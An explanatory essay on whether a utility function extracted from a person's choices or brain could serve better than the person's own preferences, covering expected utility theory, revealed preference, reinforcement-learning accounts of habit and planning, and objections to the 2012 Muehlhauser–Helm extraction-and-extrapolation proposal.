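# Descriptive and normative utility: can a utility function extracted from a person be more useful than the person's own preferences?

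## What a utility function describes and what it prescribes

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model how people spend and insure, health services use them to compare treatments, and engineers write them into machines that have to choose between actions. Researchers fit a *descriptive* utility function to what a person chooses or judges, and it is good if it matches that behaviour. A *normative* utility function (some writers speak of normative preference) ranks outcomes by what someone ought to choose for that person, and it is good if it deserves to guide the choice. People can easily treat a descriptive function as normative without noticing. Some have proposed doing so deliberately, by extracting a function from a person's choices, statements or brain and relying on it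 in place of the person's own preferences. Whether that could be an improvement depends a good deal on what the numbers mean.

### Preference and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between two things, such as tea and coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats it as an evaluation rather than a statement of fact, and as belonging to an agent, so "she prefers tea" is a different claim from "tea is better". If a person can rank a finite set of options without gaps or loops, anyone can write down numbers, called ordinal utilities, that reproduce her ranking. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 represent the same ranking.

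Averaging utilities that only rank options makes no sense, which matters when the options are risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5. If the two prospects in each pair are equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But a modeller could replace the 5 with a 10 without changing the ranking of the prospects, and the second pair would then have the higher average, 5. To compare gambles, we need utilities that represent the distances between options as well as their order.

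Blaise Pascal, in his letters to Pierre Fermat, valued a gamble at its expected money: each prize times its probability, added up. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes how that rule ran into trouble. A lottery that pays 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4, 4 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on without end has an infinite expectation, since every term adds another 50 cents. Hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should average the *utility* of their wealth instead, and he took utility to grow with the logarithm of wealth, so that each further dollar brings less satisfaction. For a gamble L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

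EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Bernoulli assumed that everyone had the same utility curve. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed finding a particular person's curve by asking her about gambles, as did the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between 400 dollars for sure and an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Since she is indifferent, u(400) = 0.5 as well. The gamble is worth 500 dollars on average, so she would give up 100 dollars of expected money to avoid the risk. We can find more points on her utility curve by asking about other gambles. If she is also indifferent between 650 dollars for sure and an even chance of 400 or 1,000, then u(650) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

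The numbers now also imply how she will make choices she was not asked about. They imply that she will take a 60 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars over a sure 400, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. They also imply that she will be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of 400 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of 1,000, since both come to 0.25.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All this assumes that she ranks gambles by expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four conditions on preferences:

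- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, then she also ranks "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are.

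The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u exists such that she ranks L at least as high as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). (It also needs a technical assumption, that the set of gambles includes every gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles in the set, and that she treats these as the simple gambles to which they reduce.)

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay 10 cents to swap A for C, 10 more to swap C for B, and 10 more to swap B for A. She then has her old stamp and 30 cents less. Continuity looks odd when one outcome is death, since many people say they would not risk their lives for 10 dollars, however small the risk. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar note. Independence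 is the most disputed condition, because many people break it when they choose one gamble from each of two pairs that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. Completeness is doubtful because a person may have no view about whether it is worse to lose the pyramids or the giant panda.

The function u is unique only up to scale and zero point. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Since the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, every expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, and the ranking of gambles stays the same. With a = 100 and b = 20, the woman's values for 0, 400 and 1,000 dollars become 20, 70 and 120, and every prediction stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Once the modeller has set two points on the scale, her indifferences determine all the other values.

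So a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and two people's utilities cannot be compared. Two holidaymakers may have identical functions over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, although one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Encyclopedia.com's *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* restricts the meaning of the distances between utilities to the context of lotteries. The woman's scale places 400 dollars halfway up because of how she trades one risk against another. It does not follow that 400 dollars would make her half as happy as 1,000.

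### A summary of choices or a measure of desire

The theorem starts from preferences and leaves open what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". This began revealed preference theory. An observer who sees a shopper take X when Y was on offer records that she prefers X to Y. The record is coherent only if her choices are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is the minimum requirement for consistency, a shopper who takes X when Y is available will not take Y and reject X from another set that contains both.

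The utility function extracted from such a record is a summary of it. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". They need not calculate it or even have the concept. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Posts on: Preference*, writes that economists usually take preference as basic and read the expected utility rule as an implicit definition of utility. On that reading, saying that the shopper took X because it had more utility for her explains nothing, since X has more utility because she would take it.

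Samuelson's full programme has few followers now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions. People also have preferences about things they will never be able to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Sensible people also break the weak axiom. For example, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but goes home when his friend offers cocaine as well as tea. The economist Amartya Sen raised a difficulty that bears directly on any plan to use people's choices to benefit them. People choose partly out of commitment to moral rules, traditions or other people, so a ranking that accounts for all their choices is not in general a ranking of how well off they would be.

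Bernoulli instead used "utility" to mean an amount of satisfaction, and many philosophers still think the number represents something real in the mind, usually strength of desire. Buchak calls this view psychological realism and its denial formalism. If formalism is right, there are no facts about a person's utilities beyond the pattern of her preferences, so when her preferences violate the four conditions, there is no utility function to extract. If realism is right, she can have a utility function and fail to act on it.

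Buchak gives the example of someone who generally gets up at seven to run but occasionally oversleeps. We would still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning. Buchak generalises this into a method of finding the set of preferences that obeys the conditions and is closest to the person's actual ones, then inferring her desires from that set. But "closest" could mean requiring the fewest changes to her actual preferences, matching the values she would endorse with a clear head, or best fitting the rest of her psychology, including what she says. These meanings could yield different utility functions, and the interpreter cannot choose between them from her behaviour alone.

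### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive uses

A researcher who uses the utility function descriptively predicts that the woman with u(400) = 0.5 will be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of 400 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of 1,000. If she firmly prefers the chance of 1,000, the prediction is wrong, and the researcher has to change the function or the theory behind it. After many such failures, psychologists developed prospect theory, a model in which people weigh gains and losses relative to their current position.

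A theorist who uses the number normatively keeps the function and the theory, and concludes instead from the same mismatch that the person's preferences are inconsistent. On this view, she ought to change at least one of them, though the four conditions do not determine which.

Decision analysts often also use utility functions prescriptively, to help a particular person with a particular decision. Suppose the woman is suing for 1,000 dollars, has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and is offered 400 to settle. Leaving aside costs, her adviser compares 0.6, the expected utility of going to court, with 0.5, the utility of 400 dollars, and tells her to refuse. The adviser is using a number that recorded her answer to a question about coin tosses as a reason for her to turn down money. If she was anxious when she answered, she will probably be anxious again, so the number may still predict her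 choices well but could be a poor basis for advice.

Ordinary definitions of utility tend to hide the change from description to prescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces utility in terms of the consequence that an individual "prefers (or should prefer)", using one function for both. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* separates the two in its section on prospect theory, classing utility theory as normative and prospect theory as descriptive. It says that prospect theory predicts human decisions better, but that this does not make it the best basis for an artificial agent's decisions.

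### Hume's gap

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals pass without remark from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, and he asked them to explain how the second could follow from the first. No set of facts about what the woman chooses entails that her adviser ought to recommend the same. That step needs a further premise, perhaps that people should get what they prefer, or that they should get what they would prefer if they were calm and well informed. Those two premises can lead to different recommendations, and watching her choose will not show which is right. Expected utility theory does not fully supply the missing premise either. Hume also held that reason cannot condemn a desire, and wrote that it is not "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. The theory's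 four conditions are just as permissive, because a person can want terrible things and still meet the requirement that preferences be consistent with each other.

### The trivial utility function

There is also a formal reason to distrust the bare claim that somebody "has a utility function", because a modeller can construct one for any agent. If the function gives the value 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else it could have done, the agent always maximises utility. Under such a function, even a man who pours salt into his coffee by mistake is maximising utility. If he had reached for the sugar instead, the modeller would have written down a different function afterwards, and he would have maximised that one.

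Such a function only copies the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation. It fits any behaviour, so no observation counts against it. It is also useless as advice, because it always ranks the option a person is going to take as the best one. The woman's function is different because it assigns values to outcomes that recur in other gambles. A few answers therefore constrain many later choices, and some of those choices can count as mistakes.

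A modeller can get around this protection and bring back the trivial function by describing outcomes finely enough. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. These preferences form a loop, so no utility function fits them. But staying at home after turning down mountaineering is arguably a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and the loop disappears once the modeller separates the two. This seems fair to Maurice, but if modellers did the same everywhere, every option in every choice would be its own outcome, and nobody could ever violate expected utility theory.

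Most philosophers therefore want to limit how finely a modeller may divide outcomes, but they disagree about what should set the limit. Broome would separate two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, so the modeller has to judge what people should care about in order to describe what they do care about. James Dreier would separate them only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. This keeps the modeller's values out of the description, but Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, so the modeller has to learn about that preference from something other than his choices.

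## The 2012 proposal to extract a hidden utility function from the brain

A person's choices may fit no utility function because they come from several sources, one of which is more orderly than the combined result. Luke Muehlhauser suggested this in a short blog post in 2012, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) made the idea part of a larger argument. Muehlhauser and Helm both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and they expected a powerful enough machine to pursue any goal exactly as stated. If its designers told it to maximise pleasure, for instance, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience.

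The 2012 proposal was based on the view that human values are too complicated to write down by hand and that people can't be trusted to report their own. In one experiment it cites, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give a man the other photograph. Very few men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Choices also seemed a poor guide to people's values, since people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

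So Muehlhauser and Helm turned to the brain. Economists had long said that people only behave *as if* they maximised utility, but the two reported that neuroscientists had found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode the expected value of each available action. On this account, the animal takes either the action with the highest value or the first one whose value passes a threshold. Utility would then be a real quantity in the brain, as psychological realists believe, and researchers might be able to measure it.

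### Three ways of valuing an action

Muehlhauser took his account of choice from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, *Models of Value and Choice*, which describes three systems that assign values to actions. The account is based on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals or machines can learn from reward and punishment which actions to take. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) lists the four parts of a typical problem: the states someone can be in, the actions they can take, the transitions from one state to another, and the utilities, which measure how good or bad each state is at the time.

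Suppose a rat can press a lever to get cheese. Its *model-based* system uses what the rat has learned about where actions lead, and works out the value of pressing from the value of the cheese:

value of pressing = P(cheese, if pressed) × u(cheese)

If the lever works nine times in ten and u(cheese) = 1, pressing is worth 0.9. If the rat then learns that someone has poisoned the cheese, and u(cheese) drops to −1, the same calculation gives −0.9, and the rat can stop without pressing the lever again. The drawback is the amount of calculation, since looking six steps ahead with ten actions at each step means comparing a million sequences.

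The *model-free* system avoids this by storing one number for each action and correcting it after each reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and each piece of cheese counts as a reward of 1, the stored value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three presses. This value summarizes past rewards but holds no information about what they were, so it stays at 0.875 when someone poisons the cheese. A rat that relied on it would keep pressing, and the value would fall only after the rat had pressed again and suffered the effects. Real rats respond to a change in the value of the food after moderate training, but keep pressing despite the change after long training. Damage to one part of the brain, the dorsolateral striatum, stops rats from forming the habit, which is some of the best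 evidence that the two systems are separate.

The *Pavlovian* system relies on built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger. In an experiment that Hershberger published in 1986, food moved away from chicks when they approached it and came within reach when they retreated. The chicks could not learn to run away from it. Muehlhauser used this to show that an animal may be unable to stop itself from approaching food, even when approaching keeps the food out of reach.

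### Extraction, then extrapolation

If all three systems contribute to choice, a person's behaviour can be inconsistent even when one of the systems is consistent. A man who sets off for his new office and finds himself on the road to the old one probably still wants to go to the new one. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that much human inconsistency might be like this. They called the other two systems "blind" and "stupid" compared with the model-based one, and expected that people who understood their own brains would disown those systems' contributions. The model-based system might then contain "something like a 'hidden' utility function" that behaviour does not consistently express.

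Their plan had two stages. Researchers would first use neuroscience to predict when the other systems overrule the model-based one, and by how much, so that they could extract its utility function. They would then extrapolate this function, working out what the person would value if she knew more and had more of the desires she wants to have. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she did not. A function extracted from Mary today might give cake a high value, and extrapolation might lower it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had already proposed extrapolating the wishes of humanity as a whole, under the name coherent extrapolated volition.)

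Muehlhauser and Helm called extraction a preliminary step. Muehlhauser was even more cautious in his post, saying that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

They also hoped that brain measurements would help combine different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this is a severe problem only if preferences are mere rankings, and that the brain encodes them as quantities. But two people's firing rates have no obvious common unit, so the long-standing problem of comparing one person's utilities with another's would remain.

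### Random errors and systematic errors

Computer scientists already had ways to learn a utility function from inconsistent choices without looking at the brain. *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) uses influence diagrams, which link a person's options, the chance events and the things she values. If an observer knows the probabilities, each choice limits what her utilities can be, because the option she takes must have at least as much expected utility as the ones she turns down. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project that Nielsen supervised, describes a method that writes these limits as inequalities and picks a utility function that satisfies all of them.

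Suppose a woman has to decide each morning whether to take an umbrella. Let d be her utility for staying dry without one, w for getting wet, and c for carrying the umbrella, which keeps her dry but is a nuisance. She takes it when the chance of rain is 30 per cent and leaves it at home when the chance is 10 per cent:

c ≥ 0.7d + 0.3w

0.9d + 0.1w ≥ c

If we set d = 1 and w = 0, then c lies between 0.7 and 0.9, which is already enough to predict what she will do on many other days. But one morning the chance of rain is 50 per cent and she leaves without the umbrella, so that

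0.5d + 0.5w ≥ c

The first two inequalities require d to be at least as large as w, and the first and third require w to be at least as large as d. All three hold only if d, w and c are equal, so the only function that explains everything she did is one on which she does not care about anything.

Nielsen and Jensen warned that methods which assume consistency may find only a trivial function like this one. They dropped the assumption and treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms learns from a batch of observations, while the other adapts as it goes and suits people whose preferences change. In their tests, both converged towards the true function, even with very few observations. Such tests require experimenters to know the decision maker's true utility function in advance, which nobody does for a real person.

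On Nielsen and Jensen's interpretation, the woman made a random slip when she left her umbrella behind on the third morning, and further observations will outweigh it. Muehlhauser and Helm would want to know whether she left it out of a habit she had formed in a dry summer. Unlike random slips, habits don't tend to average out. If she leaves the umbrella behind on most wet days, an algorithm that models errors as random will infer that she hardly minds getting wet. A researcher who could tell when she was acting from habit would not make that mistake.

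However, this may not require brain data. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers preferences from choices alone while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Human subjects shown the same choices also explained them as systematic departures from the best course of action.

### Doubts about discarding two of the systems

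Muehlhauser's post originally opened with a conversation in which Yudkowsky compared such a discovery to finding an enormous gift basket at his front door. Yudkowsky objected that this misquoted him. He had said he would be suspicious, because keeping only the part with the coherent utility function sounded too convenient, and he expected someone to announce next that love and friendship "were actually in the other two". Muehlhauser added this worry to the post. It is serious because being drawn to a friend's face looks more like a Pavlovian approach response than the result of a search through consequences, and much of the comfort of an old friendship could be habit.

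One commenter gave an evolutionary reason why something like this might happen. Natural selection has only acted on the combined output of the three systems, so no single system had to be right by itself. If the model-based system undervalues something important, the others may compensate, and a researcher who removed them would be left with the error. Another commenter asked whether a world built to satisfy people's planned goals would be enjoyable to live in, since much of their fun comes from things they do without planning.

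A different reply was that facts about what the brain computes do not easily translate into considerations about what anyone should do. A high firing rate may help cause a person to reach for the cheese without being a reason for her to have it. A related objection was that the first of the plan's two stages would not produce anything coherent for the second to use, even if the neuroscience were complete.

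The systems that Muehlhauser and Helm blamed for inconsistent choices also fit their main example poorly. That example is framing, where people change their answers when an experimenter rewords the options. Many framing experiments ask about imaginary situations that the subjects have never faced, so the subjects can't have formed habits from past rewards in them. They are presumably thinking about consequences, which involves the model-based system. If they still answer inconsistently, removing their habits is unlikely to help.

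Planning does not guarantee stable values either. "Model-based" describes how a person or animal works out the consequences of an action, and the utilities of those consequences are an input to that calculation. Dolan and Dayan point out that these utilities depend on motivation, so water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. In the poisoned cheese example, the model-free system goes wrong because its information is out of date, and the two systems may still agree that being poisoned is bad.

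Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the model-based and model-free methods as two rational algorithms for finding the best course of action. Searching through the consequences of every step on a familiar walk would take too long, and a person who tried would often do worse than one who relied on habit. On this view, habits are partly a sensible response to the time and effort that thinking takes, and a researcher should subtract only the cases in which they lead to bad choices.

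### The two-step task

Much of the human evidence for separate systems comes from a game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes it in detail. A player first chooses between two options, A and B. Each option leads to its own second stage with probability 0.7, and otherwise to the other option's second stage. There the player chooses again and either wins or does not. The chances of winning drift over time.

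Suppose A usually leads to a red room and B to a blue one. A player chooses A, lands in the blue room instead, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner becomes more likely to switch to B, which leads to the blue room more often. People's choices usually look like a mixture of the two, and researchers took this to mean that people use both systems.

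Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, proposed that players might be planning throughout, but with a wrong idea of the game. For example, a player might conclude from the unexpected trip to the blue room that A now leads there. If she then chose A again, she would be following a plan, but the standard analysis would count her choice as habit. They tested the proposal by adding a story to the game that explained the rare transitions. In early experiments, 21 people played a version with magic carpets and 24 played one with spaceships. The published study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), reports that people with more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

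In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, including Dayan (2020), give similar weight to what players know about the game. Conversely, a model-free learner who exploits regularities in where the rewards appear can look like a planner. The original game also gave players no incentive to plan, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, so some who could have planned may not have bothered.

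These results pose a problem for the 2012 proposal. If players who seem to act from habit are planning with false beliefs, a researcher who discards their "habitual" choices throws away evidence of what they want. She should keep the choices and correct for the false beliefs. But the studies do not show that people have no habits. A short game with unfamiliar symbols is a poor test for the kind of habit that takes someone to the wrong office, and researchers still distinguish habit from planning. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used a two-stage game to test whether people can learn when to plan and when to repeat what worked, and they conclude that the demands of the environment guide this choice. If so, people partly control how much they plan, and a fixed correction for habit would not carry over from one setting to another.

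The boundaries between the systems have also become less clear. Dolan and Dayan think that planning and habit are probably ends of a spectrum. One intermediate method stores predictions about which states will follow and fills in their values at the time of choice. This method adjusts well to a change in a reward but poorly to a change in the route to it, and people in experiments show signs of the same pattern.

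Dayan's third system, too, is no longer clearly separate from the other two. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, apply the distinction between model-based and model-free learning within the Pavlovian system. Some of the evidence comes from rats that learn where to find salt when they have no use for it. When researchers later induce a need for salt, the rats return to the cues they had learned to connect with it, although those cues had no particular value for them before. A stored record of past rewards could not produce this behaviour. So even an apparently automatic attraction may draw on knowledge of what a cue leads to, which makes it harder to dismiss as blind.

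### Whether the brain contains values to extract

Literally extracting a utility function also requires that the brain represent values somewhere, which was already disputed before Muehlhauser wrote. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) describes the view that the brain computes a value for each option and favours the highest, and contrasts it with theories in which the choice depends strongly on the other available options.

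The argument has since centred on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the activity of many neurons there rises and falls with the value of the options in particular tasks, but deny that this shows the neurons encode value. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), suggests instead that the brain does not represent value at all. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out that animals can manage without the region when they have experienced the values directly. They discuss a newer view that the region represents the structure of a task and helps to predict outcomes, including value.

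Camillo Padoa-Schioppa disagrees. On the BJKS Podcast, he discusses a 2020 paper in *Nature* whose title states that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices. A causal link would be much better evidence than a correlation, because a neuron's activity can track value even if the neuron has some other function.

If Hayden and Niv are right, there is no stored utility function to read, and researchers would have to infer one from behaviour, as Nielsen and Jensen did. If Padoa-Schioppa is right, there may be something to measure, but not necessarily the stable function the proposal needs. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves cite studies in which the brain's valuation of an object changes with where a person is looking and whether she thinks she owns it. A scan could therefore give a mug one value while she holds it in a shop and another after she has bought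 it.

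## The objection that an extracted function is either a mere description or already the standard

Even if Padoa-Schioppa is right and researchers one day read a stable set of values from someone's brain, they would still have to explain what the numbers are for. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, raised this problem, which does not depend on how the neuroscience turns out.

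The commenter first claimed that people would, on reflection, reject most of what all three valuation systems produce, including the model-based one. Muehlhauser agreed, since he had said only that he might embrace an *extrapolation* of the model-based system's preferences. The commenter replied that extrapolation did not fit either, because a brain's modules are "not the same kind of thing as goals".

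The commenter then guessed why Muehlhauser expected neuroscience to help. On this guess, studying the brain would give a simplified description of what a person currently prefers, and extrapolation would fix whatever was wrong with the description. The commenter called the second step "magic that can't work". Muehlhauser agreed that the two-stage process might well fail and said that it still looked incoherent to him, though ideas sometimes look incoherent until somebody clever makes them work.

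The objection itself came near the end, in brackets. The commenter could not see how a descriptive utility could be more useful than the original human, or what would make it a utility at all, unless it was already normative, "in which case it can't be 'extrapolated' any further". Extrapolation made more sense to the commenter as a way of constructing a normative preference from an algorithm that specifies behaviour. As a numbered argument, this becomes:

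1. A utility function that someone extracts from a person is either descriptive or normative.
2. If it is descriptive, it is unclear how it improves on the person it summarises.
3. If it is normative, it already says what to choose for that person, and extrapolation has nothing to add.
4. So extrapolation should start from the algorithm that specifies the person's behaviour, and should produce the normative function directly.

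The conclusion does not quite follow. Even if a descriptive function is no improvement on the person, it could still be a starting point for something better. The objector must also claim that a descriptive function is the wrong kind of thing to extrapolate from.

### Why a table of utilities is the wrong starting point

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a preference relation ranges over a specified set of alternatives, which philosophers usually take to be states of the world and economists take to be bundles of goods. A behavioural algorithm takes a person's situation, her information and the time she has to think, and returns what she does. Another commenter in the 2012 thread pointed out that the algorithm and the utility function can vary independently, since three different procedures could maximise the same function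 and one procedure could serve three different functions.

Extrapolating someone's preferences means working out how they would change if she learned new facts, heard new arguments or had longer to think. That depends on how her algorithm responds to different inputs, and a table of utilities can't take an argument as an input. A modeller could add "hearing the argument" as an outcome and give it a utility, but that number would only measure how much she wants to hear the argument, not what she would think afterwards.

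Suppose Ann and Ben each give money to hospitals every month, some in their own town and some abroad, and a researcher has ten years of their choices. The two records are identical. Both Ann and Ben are indifferent between paying for one patient in town and paying for ten equally ill patients abroad, so the researcher fits the same function to both:

u = 10 × (patients treated in town) + 1 × (patients treated abroad)

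If this month's money can treat either 2 patients in town or 15 abroad, the function assigns 20 to the town and 15 to abroad, so it correctly predicts that both will choose the town.

Now suppose a friend gives each of them an argument. It contains no new facts, since they already know how ill the foreign patients are and that the money reaches them. The friend asks whether an illness is any less bad for the person who has it because that person lives far away, and whether anything else could justify counting ten strangers as one neighbour. After thinking about this for some days, Ann would decide that nothing could, count all patients equally and pay for the 15 abroad. Ben would think just as hard, decide that he owes something special to the people he lives among, and carry on as before.

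If extrapolation means working out what they would want after hearing the argument, the right answer is 15 patients abroad for Ann and 2 in town for Ben. But anyone who extrapolates from the fitted function starts from the same place in both cases. If F is the step that fits a function to a person, and E is any method of extrapolating from that function, then

F(Ann) = F(Ben), so E(F(Ann)) = E(F(Ben))

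F removes the difference between Ann and Ben, so any E, however sophisticated, gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one of them.

One possible reply is to add hypothetical choices to the record. *CEV-inspired models*, a post that asks for concrete versions of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, starts with revealed preferences and extends them to hypothetical ones, which an AI would calculate by predicting what the person would decide in particular situations. If Ann has just heard the friend's argument in one of these situations, her record no longer matches Ben's. But to predict her decision, the AI needs a model of how she responds to arguments, which is part of her behavioural algorithm. The AI therefore already needs more than the utility function, and is relying on what the objector wanted it to start from.

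A modeller usually has a good reason for leaving such responses out, because any model of a person is an idealisation that drops some detail to keep the rest manageable. However, the 2012 thread includes a warning that the properties of descriptive idealisations do not easily carry over to normative ones. Ann's openness to argument matters little for predicting next month's donations, because in most months nobody argues with her. It may matter more than the ten years of records for working out where her money ought to go.

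### Adding more to the outcomes

A defender of utility functions can reply that the researcher's table was too crude. In a long side debate in the thread on this point, one commenter, relying on a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, held that a utility function can represent any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, as long as the function also takes in what the agent senses and remembers. Without those inputs, the commenter said, the function could not even represent someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich and would like jam next. This is fair, because a second peanut butter sandwich in a row is a different outcome from a first one.

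Richer outcomes can also account for many new facts. In the discussion under *How to determine your utility function*, a reader said they had decided that some things, such as social hobbies and having many friends, were not very important, but then tried them and enjoyed them enormously. Someone suggested that these could all be classed as things the reader would enjoy if they tried them. On that description, the reader's utilities had not changed, and only their beliefs had been wrong. In the expected utility formula, a new fact changes the probabilities but not u. A modeller who has the right u and keeps it separate from the person's beliefs can correct for new facts without going back to the person.

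This limits the objection considerably, because much of what people call extrapolation keeps the person's ends fixed and improves her choice of means. The reader with the new hobbies did add that, in practice, "things I would enjoy" gives little guidance to someone who does not know what they would enjoy.

Ann's case is different, because her information stays the same and u changes. Standard expected utility theory has no account of this, because it assumes that a person has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she believes, so an argument without new facts should leave her where she was. The modeller can again accommodate the change by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that treating 15 patients abroad before hearing the argument is one outcome and treating them afterwards is another. But the modeller can only find the utilities of the outcomes after the argument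 by working out how Ann would respond to it. If there are ten arguments, she might have heard any of 1,024 combinations, and there are more than 3.6 million orders in which she could hear all ten. The completed table of utilities is a copy of Ann's policy, and it is as useless for advice as the trivial utility function.

A critic in the thread similarly complained that splitting outcomes to remove a loop in someone's preferences, as a modeller might do for Maurice, turns the person's mistakes into things he wants. A swindler can lead a person with such preferences round the loop into a state he would hate. A function that reproduces his behaviour then has to place a high value on that state when he reaches it by being swindled.

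A subtler reply is that Ann's deepest utilities never changed. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* separates terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from proximal ones, which serve them. Perhaps Ann's terminal aim was always to relieve as much illness as possible, and she favoured her own town because she vaguely believed that illness there was worse. The argument would then have corrected that belief. This may be the right account of Ann, although *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* leaves open why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. The post adds that the division matters because people tend to think beliefs can be wrong in a way that values can't. But even if Ann's preferences divide neatly, Ben's record is the same as hers. The evidence that she cared equally about everyone all along is that the argument moved her, and the fitted function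 doesn't include that evidence.

### Functions between raw and finished

The claim that an extracted function must be either descriptive or normative is weaker than the point about Ann and Ben. Descriptive and normative are standards for judging a function, and one function can meet both. If no fact or argument would change Ben's preferences, the function that describes his choices may also be the right guide to them. *How to determine your utility function* makes the related point that if a person's utility function modelled their current behaviour, they would already be perfectly rational.

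A function can also be partly corrected. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* grades utility functions by how much thought lies behind them, from a person's first intuitions at level 0 to her impressions after a lot of deliberation at level N. Ann might at first count a neighbour as much as ten strangers, then as much as four after an evening's thought, and as much as one after a month. The function that uses four describes neither how she has been giving nor the view she would end up with, so the objector's two options do not cover it. It may still be a better guide than the function she started with, and it leaves room for further extrapolation. But the objector can answer that Ann had to do the thinking at every stage, and that nobody could have worked out the four from the ten alone.

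The claim that a normative function leaves nothing to extrapolate is close to true by definition. Once Ann has taken account of every relevant fact and argument, going over them again should change nothing. If N is the finished function and E is a sound method of extrapolation, E(N) = N. If the method changes the function, either the function was unfinished or the method is faulty.

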